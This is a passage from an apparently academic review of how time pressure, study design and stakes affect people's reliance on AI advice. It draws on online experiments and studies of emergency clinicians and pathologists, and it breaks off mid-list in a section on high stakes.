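Online studies may also make people look worse at using advice than they are. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. In a 2024 version of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, they examined 39 studies of AI advice that reported flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

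One of their examples is a hypothetical study in which people decide whether to book a flight, with advice from an AI that predicts delays. Participants know that the AI is 80% accurate but not how often flights are late. Suppose it is equally accurate for late and punctual flights, and it predicts a delay. If half of all flights are late, the chance of a delay is 80%. If only 10% are late, it is

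(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

A participant who wants to avoid mistakes should follow the AI in the first case and ignore it in the second, but cannot know which case applies. Following a wrong prediction counts as over-reliance in the study, even if the participant made a reasonable guess about how common delays are.

Clinicians have an advantage here because they know roughly how common a disease is among their patients. But that knowledge can mislead them in an experiment if the researchers have included far more cancers than a clinic would see. It is therefore hard to predict which way either group will err. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still valid. If people make more mistakes with design A than with design B, the design caused the difference, whatever the participants believed about flights.

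Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of over-reliance for a related reason. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should take the AI's advice. When the AI is wrong, most studies would count that sensible choice as over-reliance. The more reliable the tool, the more often following its wrong advice will have been a sensible choice, so a high rate of over-reliance on a very accurate medical AI would not by itself show that doctors were careless.

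### Inattentive participants

Some online participants barely try, so researchers screen them. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked participants simple questions, such as what colour the sky is, and excluded 17 of 200 people in one experiment and 11 of 113 in the other because of their answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues accepted only people with at least 50 previous submissions and an approval rating of at least 95%.

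Inattention on this scale would distort results only modestly. Suppose attentive people follow 20% of wrong advice in a two-option task. If one participant in ten clicks at random and their answers stay in the data, the overall figure rises to 23%. If those inattentive participants instead accept everything the AI says, it rises to 28%.

Participants who hand the task to a chatbot may be a worse problem, because a chatbot can also correctly answer a check question such as what colour the sky is. Their answers would show how one AI responds to another's advice. Text tasks, such as judging hotel reviews, are easier to paste into a chatbot than a 50-by-50 maze.

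### When an invented task is enough

Researchers who use invented tasks can reply that they are not trying to imitate a hospital. Vasconcelos and colleagues accept that few people will ever solve mazes with an AI. They claim that people skip checking the AI's advice when checking takes too much effort, and mazes let the researchers vary that effort while keeping everything else the same.

This reply works when the mechanism depends on something clinicians share with the participants and nothing in clinical work is likely to cancel it. The claim about effort fits both conditions well. Doctors have limited attention too, and training doesn't make a long document as quick to check as a single sentence. Researchers could also test the claim on doctors by randomly giving some a link to the exact passage in a guideline and others a link to the whole guideline. If the claim is right, the first group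 should catch more of the AI's errors.

The reply is weaker for the finding that people inherit an AI's mistakes, because the students had seen only a dozen or so practice samples of Lindsay Syndrome before they met the AI. A dermatologist with 20 years' experience can check an AI's advice against thousands of earlier cases, while a trainee who has used the AI since the first week may have almost no experience of diagnosing without it. The experiment is therefore better evidence of a risk for doctors in training than for senior doctors.

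The reply fails when someone wants to know how large an effect is or which of two interfaces is better. Both depend on the relative strength of several mechanisms, which the researcher sets in an invented task by choosing the error rate, the difficulty and the effort of checking. An experiment also cannot reveal behaviour that its task rules out, such as the way the sepsis physicians repaired poor advice.

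## Time pressure in online experiments

Online experiments can test how time pressure affects lay people who have AI advice, which is half of the premise. The effect seems to depend on whether people see the advice before or after forming their own view.

### What counts as time pressure

Online experiments create time pressure without urgency, since no patient gets worse while a participant thinks. *Time pressure* is what people feel when they have, or think they have, less time than a task needs. *Urgency* depends on how quickly harm grows while nobody acts, so a stroke is urgent even if the doctor is calm and the department is empty. *Workload* is the amount of work, which can be heavy even when no single decision is rushed. *Stress* is the response of body and mind to a demand, such as a deadline or an angry relative.

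Studies create time pressure in different ways. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, found that people took about 20 minutes to do a writing task with no time limit, then gave participants in the main experiment either 10 or 30 minutes. Swaroop and colleagues gave everyone in their second experiment 20 minutes and varied only whether timers appeared on the screen. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, participants had to judge a hotel review within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. They took about that long when untimed but finished in 20 seconds under the limit, so a visible clock can evidently rush people who have enough time.

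### Anchoring

The usual explanation for how time pressure affects advice-taking is *anchoring*. People start from the first answer they meet and adjust away from it, usually too little. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, trace the idea to Tversky and Kahneman (1974). Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. On a later interpretation, stopping early is a reasonable way to save time at the expense of some accuracy. If so, people in a hurry should stop sooner and end up closer to the answer they started from.

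Rastogi and colleagues express several such biases in one formula. In a choice between two answers, the odds that a person gives to the AI's answer are

Odds = (evidence in the case)^α × (evidence from the advice)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An ideal reasoner has exponents of 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1, so the reasoner gives the advice too much weight.

Suppose the facts of a case count 4 to 1 against the AI's answer, and a participant believes the AI is right three times out of four, so its advice counts 3 to 1 in favour. With no prior leaning, the odds for the AI's answer are 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, and the participant should reject it. If the participant overweights the advice, with a β of 1.5, the odds become about 1.3 and the participant accepts it. A participant who weighs the advice correctly but only skims the case will also accept it, because an α of 0.5 turns the 1/4 into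 1/2, which gives odds of 1.5.

Hurry could plausibly do either, so a higher rate of agreement under a timer doesn't by itself demonstrate anchoring.

### The alien prescriptions

The most complete online test is a pair of experiments by Swaroop and colleagues in which participants prescribed medicines to aliens. In one puzzle, the alien was thirsty, vomiting and bloated, with a migraine and brain fog. The puzzle's rules allowed tranquilizers only for an alien with thirst, bloating, migraine and low blood pressure. Low blood pressure was not observed, but under another rule brain fog causes it, so tranquilizers were correct. Vitamins were also acceptable but treated fewer symptoms. The AI's explanation included the missing step, in this case low blood pressure, which made the advice fairly easy to check.

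The best medicine scored 1, the second-best 0.5 and a wrong one 0. On this scale, the AI's accuracy was 0.70. Participants under time pressure saw two timers. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with ten seconds left and red at zero, then continuing into negative numbers. With AI-after, participants had another 20 seconds to reconsider once the advice appeared. There was no penalty for running over time.

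In the second experiment, each of the 316 participants worked either with timers throughout or without them. The table shows the averages without timers, then with them.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-before | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| AI-after | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mixture | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

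With AI-before, the timers nearly halved the time per alien and raised over-reliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008). With AI-after, over-reliance rose by 8 points, with a rough interval of −5 to 21 based on the published standard errors. The difference between the two increases is 10 points, with an interval from about −7 to 27, so the experiment does not establish that time pressure raises over-reliance more when the advice comes first.

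Under time pressure, accuracy with AI-before fell by only three points, even though over-reliance rose by 18 points. The AI's advice was imperfect for 40% of the aliens, so the extra copying affected about seven aliens in a hundred. Even if each of those copied answers had replaced the best medicine, accuracy would have fallen by about five points, and participants may have recovered some of that loss by following good advice more often. Accuracy without AI fell by 15 points, so the benefit of seeing the AI's advice first grew from 0.11 to 0.23.

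Swaroop and colleagues counted any match with wrong or second-best advice as over-reliance, including matches that participants would have reached alone. This matters more under a timer, because hurried people may settle for the second-best medicine without any help. If people without AI lost accuracy only in this way, they would have chosen the second-best medicine for an extra 30% of aliens, and matches with imperfect advice would have risen by 15 points even if nobody had looked at the AI. If they instead chose wrongly at random among five medicines, matches would have risen by only about three points. The 18-point rise may therefore reflect mostly the AI's influence or mostly hurried choices that people would have made without it.

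Comparing hurried participants with one another avoids this problem, because they all had the same reasons to be careless. Their over-reliance was 0.59 with AI-before and 0.44 with AI-after (p = 0.04). Without timers, over-reliance did not differ significantly among the groups with AI. These results are the experiment's best evidence that the order of advice matters when people are in a hurry.

### Habits that outlast the timer

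In the first experiment, each of the 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Over-reliance with AI-before was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.13).

This conflicts with the second experiment less than it appears to, because most of the answers given without a timer came from people who had already learned to hurry. People who started without timers slowed down for their first block, but once they had worked under a timer, they stayed fast in later blocks without one. With AI-before, participants averaged 48 seconds per alien without timers, compared with 76 seconds for participants in the second experiment who never saw a timer. A participant's over-reliance in the first block predicted their later over-reliance only if that block had timers.

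Work in an emergency department alternates between rushed and quiet periods. If the effect of time pressure persists into the quiet periods, a study that compares the two within the same doctors could miss it. People may also have become quicker with practice, though practice alone would not explain why the change came after the timed block.

### Speed against accuracy

Swaroop and colleagues concluded that AI-before offers the better trade-off under time pressure, because it was faster than AI-after and about as accurate. At the average speeds in their second experiment, a hurried participant would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes with AI-before and 22 with AI-after. The participant would score about 22 points with AI-before and lose about eight to wrong or second-best prescriptions, compared with about 17 scored and five lost with AI-after. Which is better depends on whether leaving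 a patient untreated does more harm than treating one badly, which cannot be determined from the puzzles.

The trade-off also differed between people. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers split participants into those who over-relied more and those who over-relied less. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the half who over-relied more scored 55% with AI-before and 70% with AI-after. The other half did about equally well with both and were quicker with AI-before. Because the split was based on how often people copied errors, it partly guarantees that one half will be less accurate. But over-reliance in the first ten minutes also predicted over-reliance in the last ten, so a system might be able to learn whom to slow down, and on which cases. Personality questionnaires did little to identify these people beforehand.

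### When less time means less reliance

Rastogi and colleagues found the same tendency to favour advice that comes first, but they enforced their time limits instead of showing a clock that people could ignore. In their first experiment, 47 workers on Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass a course, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The workers had first practised on 15 students and learned the right answers. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, then reversed eight of its correct predictions to see who would notice.

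Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early, so they gained nothing by rushing. They disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other predictions about 10% of the time at every limit, so extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree with any prediction. The estimated effect of 15 more seconds was about 15 percentage points, but the interval is wide, from roughly 2 to 27, because each person saw only two reversed predictions at each limit.

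Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found an apparently opposite result. Their participants estimated counts and solved spatial puzzles, giving a first answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and a final answer afterward. The researchers limited the time for each answer separately. Participants were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final answer. The effect of shortening the time for the first answer depended on the task.

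Anchoring explains both results if people anchor on whichever answer came first. Participants in Rastogi and colleagues' study saw the AI's prediction first, so they needed time to move away from it. In Cao and colleagues' study, participants chose their own answer first and generally stuck to it, so they needed time to move towards the AI's.

Timings from another experiment fit this account. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants answered, saw the AI's suggestion and answered again. The second decision took about 54% as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. A short limit on the second decision therefore mainly affects cases of disagreement, the only ones where advice can change the answer. A simpler explanation could also explain Cao and colleagues' result, since people who have no time to consider a suggestion will keep their own answer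 whether or not it anchors them.

### Evidence that does not fit neatly

The hotel-review experiment in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* used AI-after with 302 crowd workers, and half of the advice was wrong. Among participants who saw explanations written by ChatGPT, RAIR and RSR both fell significantly under the 30-second limit. In the models covering all participants, pressure had a credible association only with lower RSR, meaning that hurried people gave up more of their right answers. If they had been clinging to their first answers, RSR should have risen and RAIR should have fallen.

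This may be because the limit covered the whole decision, so participants also rushed their first answer and perhaps had little reason to stick to it. It may also be because people judging these reviews alone do barely better than guessing. One participant reported checking the untimed reviews for typos and missing punctuation, but accepting the AI's answer on the timed ones. The small rise in over-reliance with AI-after in the alien experiment could also come from rushed first answers, since that experiment timed both steps. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an experiment on pathology images, likewise reports slightly more reliance under time pressure, 0.55 with it and 0.49 without on a scale from 0 to 1.

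These explanations came after the results, so they are weaker support than a prediction would have been. But they suggest a more careful version of the account, in which people stick with a first answer only if they had some reason to believe it.

More time may not be enough to stop people anchoring on the AI's prediction, either. In a second experiment with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI had low confidence and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. When a low-confidence prediction was wrong, these participants were right 37.5% of the time, hardly better than those who had 18 seconds for every student (36.4%). The figure rose to 43.8% among participants who got the extra time and were also told that the AI's confidence was low. People who had 25 seconds and never saw the AI's prediction were right 61.8% of the time, so most of the accuracy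 lost to wrong advice was still lost when people had both extra time and a warning.

### Chatbots and open-ended tasks

In all of these experiments the AI's advice was a single answer. Zhi and colleagues studied more open-ended help. Their 393 participants, recruited through Prolific, played city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to clean up water it had polluted. They read seven documents, some biased or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o that had access to all the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references and comments on how trustworthy a source was, and lost points for errors and repetition.

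| Access to the chatbot | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.8 | 4.5 |
| Throughout | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Last third of the time | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| None | 2.8 | 5.8 |

The chatbot's effect depended on how much time people had (p < 0.001 for the interaction). With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it at the end, but not significantly better than those who never had it. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly.

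With an extra 20 minutes, participants who had begun alone added about two arguments that the chatbot had not given them, while those who had begun with the chatbot added almost none. Participants who had the chatbot only for the first third of the time then had 20 minutes to work without it, but still added few arguments of their own. This looks like anchoring in a task with no single right answer, although some participants may just have felt that they had done enough.

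The result for late access supports the idea that people need time to use a second opinion. In the 10-minute condition, 38% of people who got the chatbot at the end said they could not use it effectively. In the 30-minute condition, some people used it to find arguments against their own position, and their essays were less one-sided than those of people without it. In their tests, the researchers found no case of the chatbot misrepresenting a document, so the experiment shows how timing affects the use of accurate help but not what happens when a hurried person gets inaccurate help.

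### What anchoring predicts for an emergency physician

In the alien puzzles, participants could not tell at a glance which medicine an alien needed, so with AI-before the AI's answer was always the first one available. An emergency physician may have a diagnosis in mind from the ambulance crew's report or the way a patient is breathing before any software gives advice. In that case, an interface that designers would call AI-before is AI-after in practice.

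If anchoring works as the online results suggest, time pressure should make this physician more likely to keep the first impression, right or wrong. RSR would rise and RAIR would fall. The main danger would be that the physician has no time to consider good advice, whereas the headline result of the alien experiment points to the danger of accepting bad advice too quickly.

How much this matters depends on the AI. The experts in the earlier worked example were right 85% of the time alone and had a RAIR and RSR of 0.65. If time pressure lowered their RAIR to 0.45 and raised their RSR to 0.85, their final accuracy with the example's AI, which was right 75% of the time, would rise from about 84% to 86%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of theirs, it would fall from about 93% to 91%. Both comparisons assume that time pressure doesn't make the experts'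 initial answers less accurate, which is optimistic.

The prediction reverses when the AI's advice comes first, for instance when software marks a scan or ranks patients before the physician has seen them. Time pressure should then make the physician rely more on the AI, as it did in the alien prescribing task. The original prediction should also hold less strongly when a case is so puzzling that the physician has hardly any first impression, as in the hotel review task. An experiment could test these predictions by varying whether physicians see the case or the advice first, separately limiting the time before and after the advice, and measuring RAIR and RSR.

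## Time pressure on emergency clinicians

Which of the two anchoring predictions applies to an emergency physician depends on whether a first impression forms before the AI's advice arrives.

### How emergency clinicians decide quickly

Experienced clinicians notice a patient's skin colour, posture, breathing and voice within seconds of meeting them, according to *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations*. In *Mental model for information processing and decision-making in emergency care*, participants also formed a first assumption within seconds, on little evidence, and began treatment before they were sure what was wrong. One gave a patient an oxygen mask while considering whether the patient might also need a defibrillator.

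The psychologist Gary Klein observed emergency responders, including nurses and firefighters, and called their method *recognition-primed decision making*. *Addressing the Humans in the Delivery Room* explains that experts recognise a pattern from earlier cases, apply it to the new one, and watch the effect of their actions to check whether they were right. Emergency clinicians reason deliberately too. Physicians and nurses in *inproTeamED* combined their overall impression with vital signs, scans and the patient's history, but said that the impression alone could lead them to order closer monitoring or more tests.

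Speed can be a sign of skill. In *The pace of a trauma resuscitation*, teams led by experienced trauma surgeons announced a treatment plan about six minutes sooner than teams led by less experienced ones. A deadline that rushes a novice may therefore leave an expert with time to spare, so the premise that time pressure shifts both groups alike could be wrong.

Emergency work also differs from a timed puzzle in how information arrives and who decides. Before an injured child reaches Children's National Hospital in Washington, the ambulance crew may report the cause of injury and the vital signs. The trauma team then checks the child's airway, breathing, circulation and mental state before examining the child from head to toe. An AI system gets most of this information no earlier than the team does, whereas software can analyse a scan before the radiologist opens it. A surgeon and an emergency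 physician lead the trauma team together, so the decision may not belong to one person.

Emergency physicians are also interrupted often. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* cites averages of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians and 3.9 for primary care physicians. It is less clear whether interruptions cause wrong decisions. The review *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work* describes an observational study of 36 emergency physicians in which interruptions were associated with more task errors, but the three experiments in *Failure to demonstrate* found no effect on diagnosis. The association may arise because busy periods bring both more interruptions and more errors.

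### Timed decisions about injured children

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI advice on 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers from six American hospital systems. All were certified in trauma care. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Sixteen of the surgical group were residents, who had about four years' experience on average.

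Each participant watched 12 filmed vignettes based on real cases at Children's National. A voiceover gave the ambulance report and then the examination findings, while a monitor showed vital signs. The participant had to say whether the child needed each of five life-saving interventions. The researchers analysed two of them, blood transfusion and brain surgery. The voiceovers lasted 91 seconds on average, and a countdown clock allowed 30 seconds more.

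Three vignettes had no AI. In another three, a display collected the findings as the voiceover reported them and highlighted abnormal ones. The remaining six had the same display, followed after the voiceover by a risk estimate and a recommendation on each of the two interventions. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of each participant's 12 recommendations wrong. They told participants that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

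After excluding one participant who had technical problems, the researchers were left with 816 decisions. The table compares the odds of a correct decision across the three conditions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Information and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 | 1.21–2.70 |
| Information alone, against no AI | 1.26 | 0.79–1.98 |
| Information and recommendation, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96–2.14 |

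Participants did better with the full display than without AI. Information alone could still help, because the interval for its effect includes a benefit as large as 1.80. Neither display detectably changed how long people took.

Without AI, participants answered about 56% of these yes-or-no questions correctly, little better than guessing. The researchers chose cases in which the need for one of the interventions was borderline. The result therefore applies to hard decisions, where people make many mistakes that a fairly accurate AI could correct, and is weak evidence about routine ones.

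The recommendations may account for only part of the benefit. Participants settled on some answers during the voiceover, before any recommendation had appeared. Those answers were right 64% of the time in the vignettes with recommendations, compared with 55% in those with information alone and 56% in those without AI.

Some of this early lead is an artefact, because wrong answers that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation are not counted among the early answers. But only 16 decisions changed from wrong to right at that stage. If all 16 are counted as early errors, about 61% of the early answers are still right. The rest of the lead could be due to chance or a difference between cases. Participants may also have worked more carefully when they expected the AI to contradict them.

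### How the measure changes the result

Participants often decided before they had heard the whole case. In about half of all decisions, they gave a first answer after the ambulance report and vital signs but before the examination findings. They changed their answer in only 11% of decisions. In about a third of decisions in the vignettes with advice (134 of 408), they had answered and moved on before the advice appeared.

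This timing matters for measuring over-reliance. A wrong recommendation was on the screen in 71 decisions, and 34 of these ended with the same wrong answer. Swaroop and colleagues counted every match with wrong advice as over-reliance in the alien prescriptions, and by that measure the rate here was 48%.

However, participants had chosen 26 of those 34 wrong answers before the recommendation appeared and kept them afterward. They gave another six as their first answer after seeing the advice, and switched from the right answer to the wrong one in only two cases. Even if the AI caused all eight later errors, it misled people in about 11% of the 71 decisions. The 26 early errors may well be due to the difficulty of the cases, since the researchers gave wrong recommendations only on borderline interventions.

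One can also calculate the other measures from the published counts, using decisions in which the participant answered before the advice appeared and then stayed to see it.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matches wrong advice | 34 of 71 | 48% |
| Right answers changed to wrong, as a share of all initial disagreements | 2 of 97 | 2% |
| RSR: right answers kept against wrong advice | 29 of 31 | 94% |
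| RAIR: wrong answers corrected after right advice | 15 of 66 | 23% |

These clinicians rarely gave up a right answer, but they left 51 wrong ones in place while a correct recommendation was on the screen. The last row suggests that a warning or a delay to stop staff from copying the AI would address the smaller problem. A hospital might still add one if it saw only the first row.

The sample is small, so the percentages are imprecise. Treating each decision as independent gives rough intervals of 79% to 98% for RSR and 14% to 34% for RAIR. Decisions by the same person are probably related, so the true uncertainty is larger. Both measures also exclude the third of decisions that participants completed before the advice appeared, when it was too late to help them.

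### Whether time pressure was the cause

A high RSR and a low RAIR fit the anchoring account, but that account predicts how both change under time pressure. Mastrianni and colleagues put every participant under time pressure in every vignette, so their experiment has no unhurried decisions for comparison.

Doctors can be this reluctant to change their answers without a countdown, so time pressure may not be needed to explain the pattern. Chen and colleagues' radiologists also answered before seeing the AI's advice, in an experiment that was not about time limits, and had almost the same RSR (89%) and RAIR (27%). The two groups differed in specialty, task and much else, so the similarity doesn't prove that time pressure had no effect.

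The time limit may not have put much pressure on the trauma clinicians. They ran out of time in only eight of 816 decisions, and many moved on with time left. They may have answered early because they normally work that way, since a trauma leader who waited for every finding before preparing blood could lose a bleeding patient.

Their attitudes to the AI are another possible explanation. Twelve participants said they had ignored the recommendations, some because they did not know how the researchers had trained the system or thought its advice lacked nuance. Eighteen said they had considered them. One emergency physician found even wrong advice useful because "it forces me to stop and think". Participants also could not have known that the AI, which was right 75% of the time, was considerably more accurate than they were on these cases. A physician who is usually right about transfusions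 could reasonably have kept a first answer that happened to be wrong.

In the experiment, recommendations always came last, so the results do not show whether earlier ones would have corrected more mistakes or misled more people. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that earlier advice could influence the team before it prepares the wrong treatment, but the AI would have less information and make more mistakes. Participants also worked alone, whereas in a real trauma room a colleague might notice a recommendation that the leader had missed.

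### Pathologists against a countdown

One experiment varied how much time clinicians had when using AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, of whom 25 were pathologists and most had more than 15 years' experience. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* reports the same experiment on pathology images, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

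The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too little tumour DNA. Each expert judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with estimates from a real AI system on the screen. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The image began to blur after three-quarters of the time, but they could still answer after the countdown ended.

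On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (interval for the increase: about 0.01 to 0.11). This fits what anchoring predicts when advice comes first, because the experts saw the AI's estimate together with the image and had probably forgotten their own estimate from two weeks earlier.

However, less careful estimates could produce the same increase. The scale is similar to the weight of advice but ignores whether an answer moves toward the advice or away from it. Suppose an expert first says 40%, then sees the AI's estimate of 60% and says 30%. The answer has moved ten points and is now 30 points from the AI's, so the expert scores 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25 for reliance despite moving away from the advice. If a countdown makes estimates more erratic, the score can rise without anyone paying more attention to the AI.

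Rosbach and colleagues also ran regressions that take direction into account. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, while the weight of the expert's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. But in the countdown condition, the experts had also made their earlier estimates under time pressure, and those estimates were less accurate. Erratic first estimates reflect the experts' views of the images less closely, so a regression tends to give them less weight and the AI's estimates more. A group that judged the images twice without AI, both with and without the countdown, would have shown how much of the change came from this effect.

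The experts replaced a right answer with a wrong one that matched the AI's equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 decisions under each condition. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of genetic test.

In those cases, the final estimate was off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. But with 19 cases in each condition, a rough interval for the difference runs from an error 4 points smaller under the countdown to one 21 points larger, so the difference may be due to chance.

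More experienced experts relied less on the AI. Reliance fell by 0.06 (interval 0.02 to 0.09) with each step up a four-step scale of experience, a difference about as large as the effect of the countdown. Rosbach and colleagues did not test whether the countdown affected experienced people less, which is the question most relevant to the premise about time pressure. Only two participants had less than five years' experience, so such a test would probably not have detected a difference.

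The experiment also differs from emergency medicine. Pathologists do not usually face a deadline for each image, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, but feel pressure from the number of samples waiting. Emergency patients can also deteriorate while a clinician decides, a risk that pathologists do not face when estimating a percentage.

### Time limits without AI advice

Hurried clinicians also get less from other kinds of help. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues (2020) asked 109 people in Australia 16 clinical questions, such as whether a patient who had just had a heart attack could use nicotine replacement. Eighty-five were final-year medical students, 16 were physicians and eight were nurses. They answered from their own knowledge, then again after searching the medical literature for up to three, six or nine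 minutes per question.

| Time pressure that participants reported | Right before searching | Right after searching |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 36% | 65% |
| Medium | 35% | 55% |
| High | 31% | 41% |

People who felt hurried corrected fewer wrong answers and abandoned more right ones. If searching worked like AI advice, this would mean that both RAIR and RSR fell, as they did in the hotel review experiment. It would also be evidence against the prediction that hurried people stick to their first answer.

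The comparison is weaker than it looks because the table groups answers by how hurried people said they felt, not by the time limit the researchers had randomly assigned. Someone who searches for six minutes without success will naturally say there was not enough time, so difficulty in finding the answer could have caused both the wrong answer and the feeling of pressure. Comparing the three-, six- and nine-minute limits would have avoided this problem.

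van der Vegt and colleagues report that students, physicians and nurses showed similar patterns. That is some evidence that time pressure affects trainees and practising clinicians alike, but 24 clinicians are too few to rule out a large difference. Searching also takes more work than reading a recommendation. A shortage of time may therefore harm people less when an AI gives them an answer directly, although they will also have less chance to see the evidence behind it.

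Time limits can change the value of AI advice even if they don't change how people treat it. *The PERFORM Study* (Martinelli, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 trainee obstetricians and gynaecologists without AI advice. They answered 73.2% of questions correctly without a time limit and 49.6% with one. Part of the fall probably came from harder questions, because the timed set used different questions and eight language models also scored lower on it, at 67.5% compared with 76.9%. Subtracting the models' fall of 9.4 points from the trainees' 23.6 leaves about 14 points that the time limit may have caused.

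If time pressure makes clinicians err more often, an AI has more mistakes to correct. The experts in the earlier worked example lost about one percentage point of accuracy by using an AI that was right 75% of the time. Suppose that time pressure reduced their unaided accuracy from 85% to 71%, that their errors were independent of the AI's, and that RAIR and RSR both stayed at 0.65. Advice would then raise their accuracy to about 79%. AI could therefore help a hospital more on busy nights, even if its doctors respond to advice in the same way as usual.

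### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have tested professionals and lay people on the same task with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. The closest study, cited in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, did not include AI advice. In it, novices and professional facial examiners both matched faces less accurately when they saw them for two seconds instead of 30. This does not show whether time pressure would change either group's reliance on software.

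Studies of clinicians using AI measure time as an outcome more often than they vary it. In *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists*, 11 radiologists spent an average of 13.3 seconds on a chest X-ray with AI and 14.8 seconds without it. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, AI cut reading time by 38%, while the share of cancers that radiologists found fell by 7%. These studies raise the possibility that AI advice makes clinicians hurry, but they do not show how clinicians who are already hurried respond to the advice.

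Records from ordinary practice are also hard to interpret, because the busiest times may bring different patients. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* examined 159,630 heart tracings that software had interpreted. Physicians changed about 30% of the interpretations, and did so more often outside normal working hours. Fewer staff may be on duty then, and busy doctors may defer to software less. Or patients who need a heart tracing at night may be sicker, with tracings that the software more often gets wrong.

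In triage, where staff decide which patients to treat first, even this kind of evidence is scarce. Nurses in *Triage Knowledge and Practice and Associated Factors* took an average of 1.41 minutes per patient and made more mistakes on the busier evening shift than at night, but they worked without AI. The review *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* notes a lack of empirical trials.

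Researchers could fill the gap by comparing four groups on the same cases with the same advice: clinicians and lay people, each with and without time pressure. The main difficulty is recruiting enough people. In the second alien experiment, which had about 40 people per group, the estimated effect of the timers on over-reliance with AI-before had a standard error of about 7 percentage points. If clinicians varied as much as those participants, an experiment with 40 people per group could estimate the difference between clinicians' and lay people's responses to time pressure only to within about 19 points. Narrowing that to 10 points would take about 145 people per group, or 290 clinicians. The crisis hotline experiment recruited 438, so this is feasible.

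Testing each person with and without a timer would require fewer clinicians, but participants in the first alien experiment kept hurrying after the timer was removed. The task would also have to be one that lay people can attempt and clinicians know well, such as judging photographs of moles. It would test the premise about time pressure, but it would not reproduce an emergency department because it would leave out the ambulance report, the interruptions and the rest of the team.

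## What high stakes change

The last of the four premises is that higher stakes don't change how people rely on AI advice. "Stakes" can mean the decision-maker's pay, the patient's outcome, the decision-maker's *accountability* (having to justify the decision to someone) or legal *liability* (the risk that a court will find the decision negligent and award damages).

Pay is the only stake that online researchers can easily vary, and they usually keep it small. In the first alien experiment, the $3 prize for the best performer in each group was worth about 7 cents to an average participant. Researchers can describe an imaginary disease as fatal, but a wrong answer doesn't harm a real patient. They can tell participants to expect questions about their answers, but participants can close the browser to avoid them. Participants also can't be sued for choosing the wrong treatment.

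The four kinds of stakes can also conflict. Suppose an AI flags a possible brain bleed on a scan, but the physician, having examined the patient, puts the chance of a bleed at 1%, and missing a bleed would harm the patient 50 times as much as an unnecessary second scan. Sending the patient home then has an expected harm of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, compared with 1 for the scan, so the physician should send the patient home. But a physician who also fears the consequences of having overridden the AI might give a missed bleed a weight of 150. That raises the weighted risk of sending the patient home to 1.5, so the physician orders the scan. A study would record this as following wrong advice, although the physician never believed it.

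### Two rival arguments

People who expect high stakes to reduce over-reliance make four assumptions:

1. Checking advice takes effort, and people make that effort when they expect it to pay.
2. High stakes make a right answer worth more.
3. People put their extra effort into checking the advice.
4. Checking lets them tell right advice from wrong.

The rival argument is that high stakes make people seek cover:

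1. Deciders want to avoid blame as well as mistakes.
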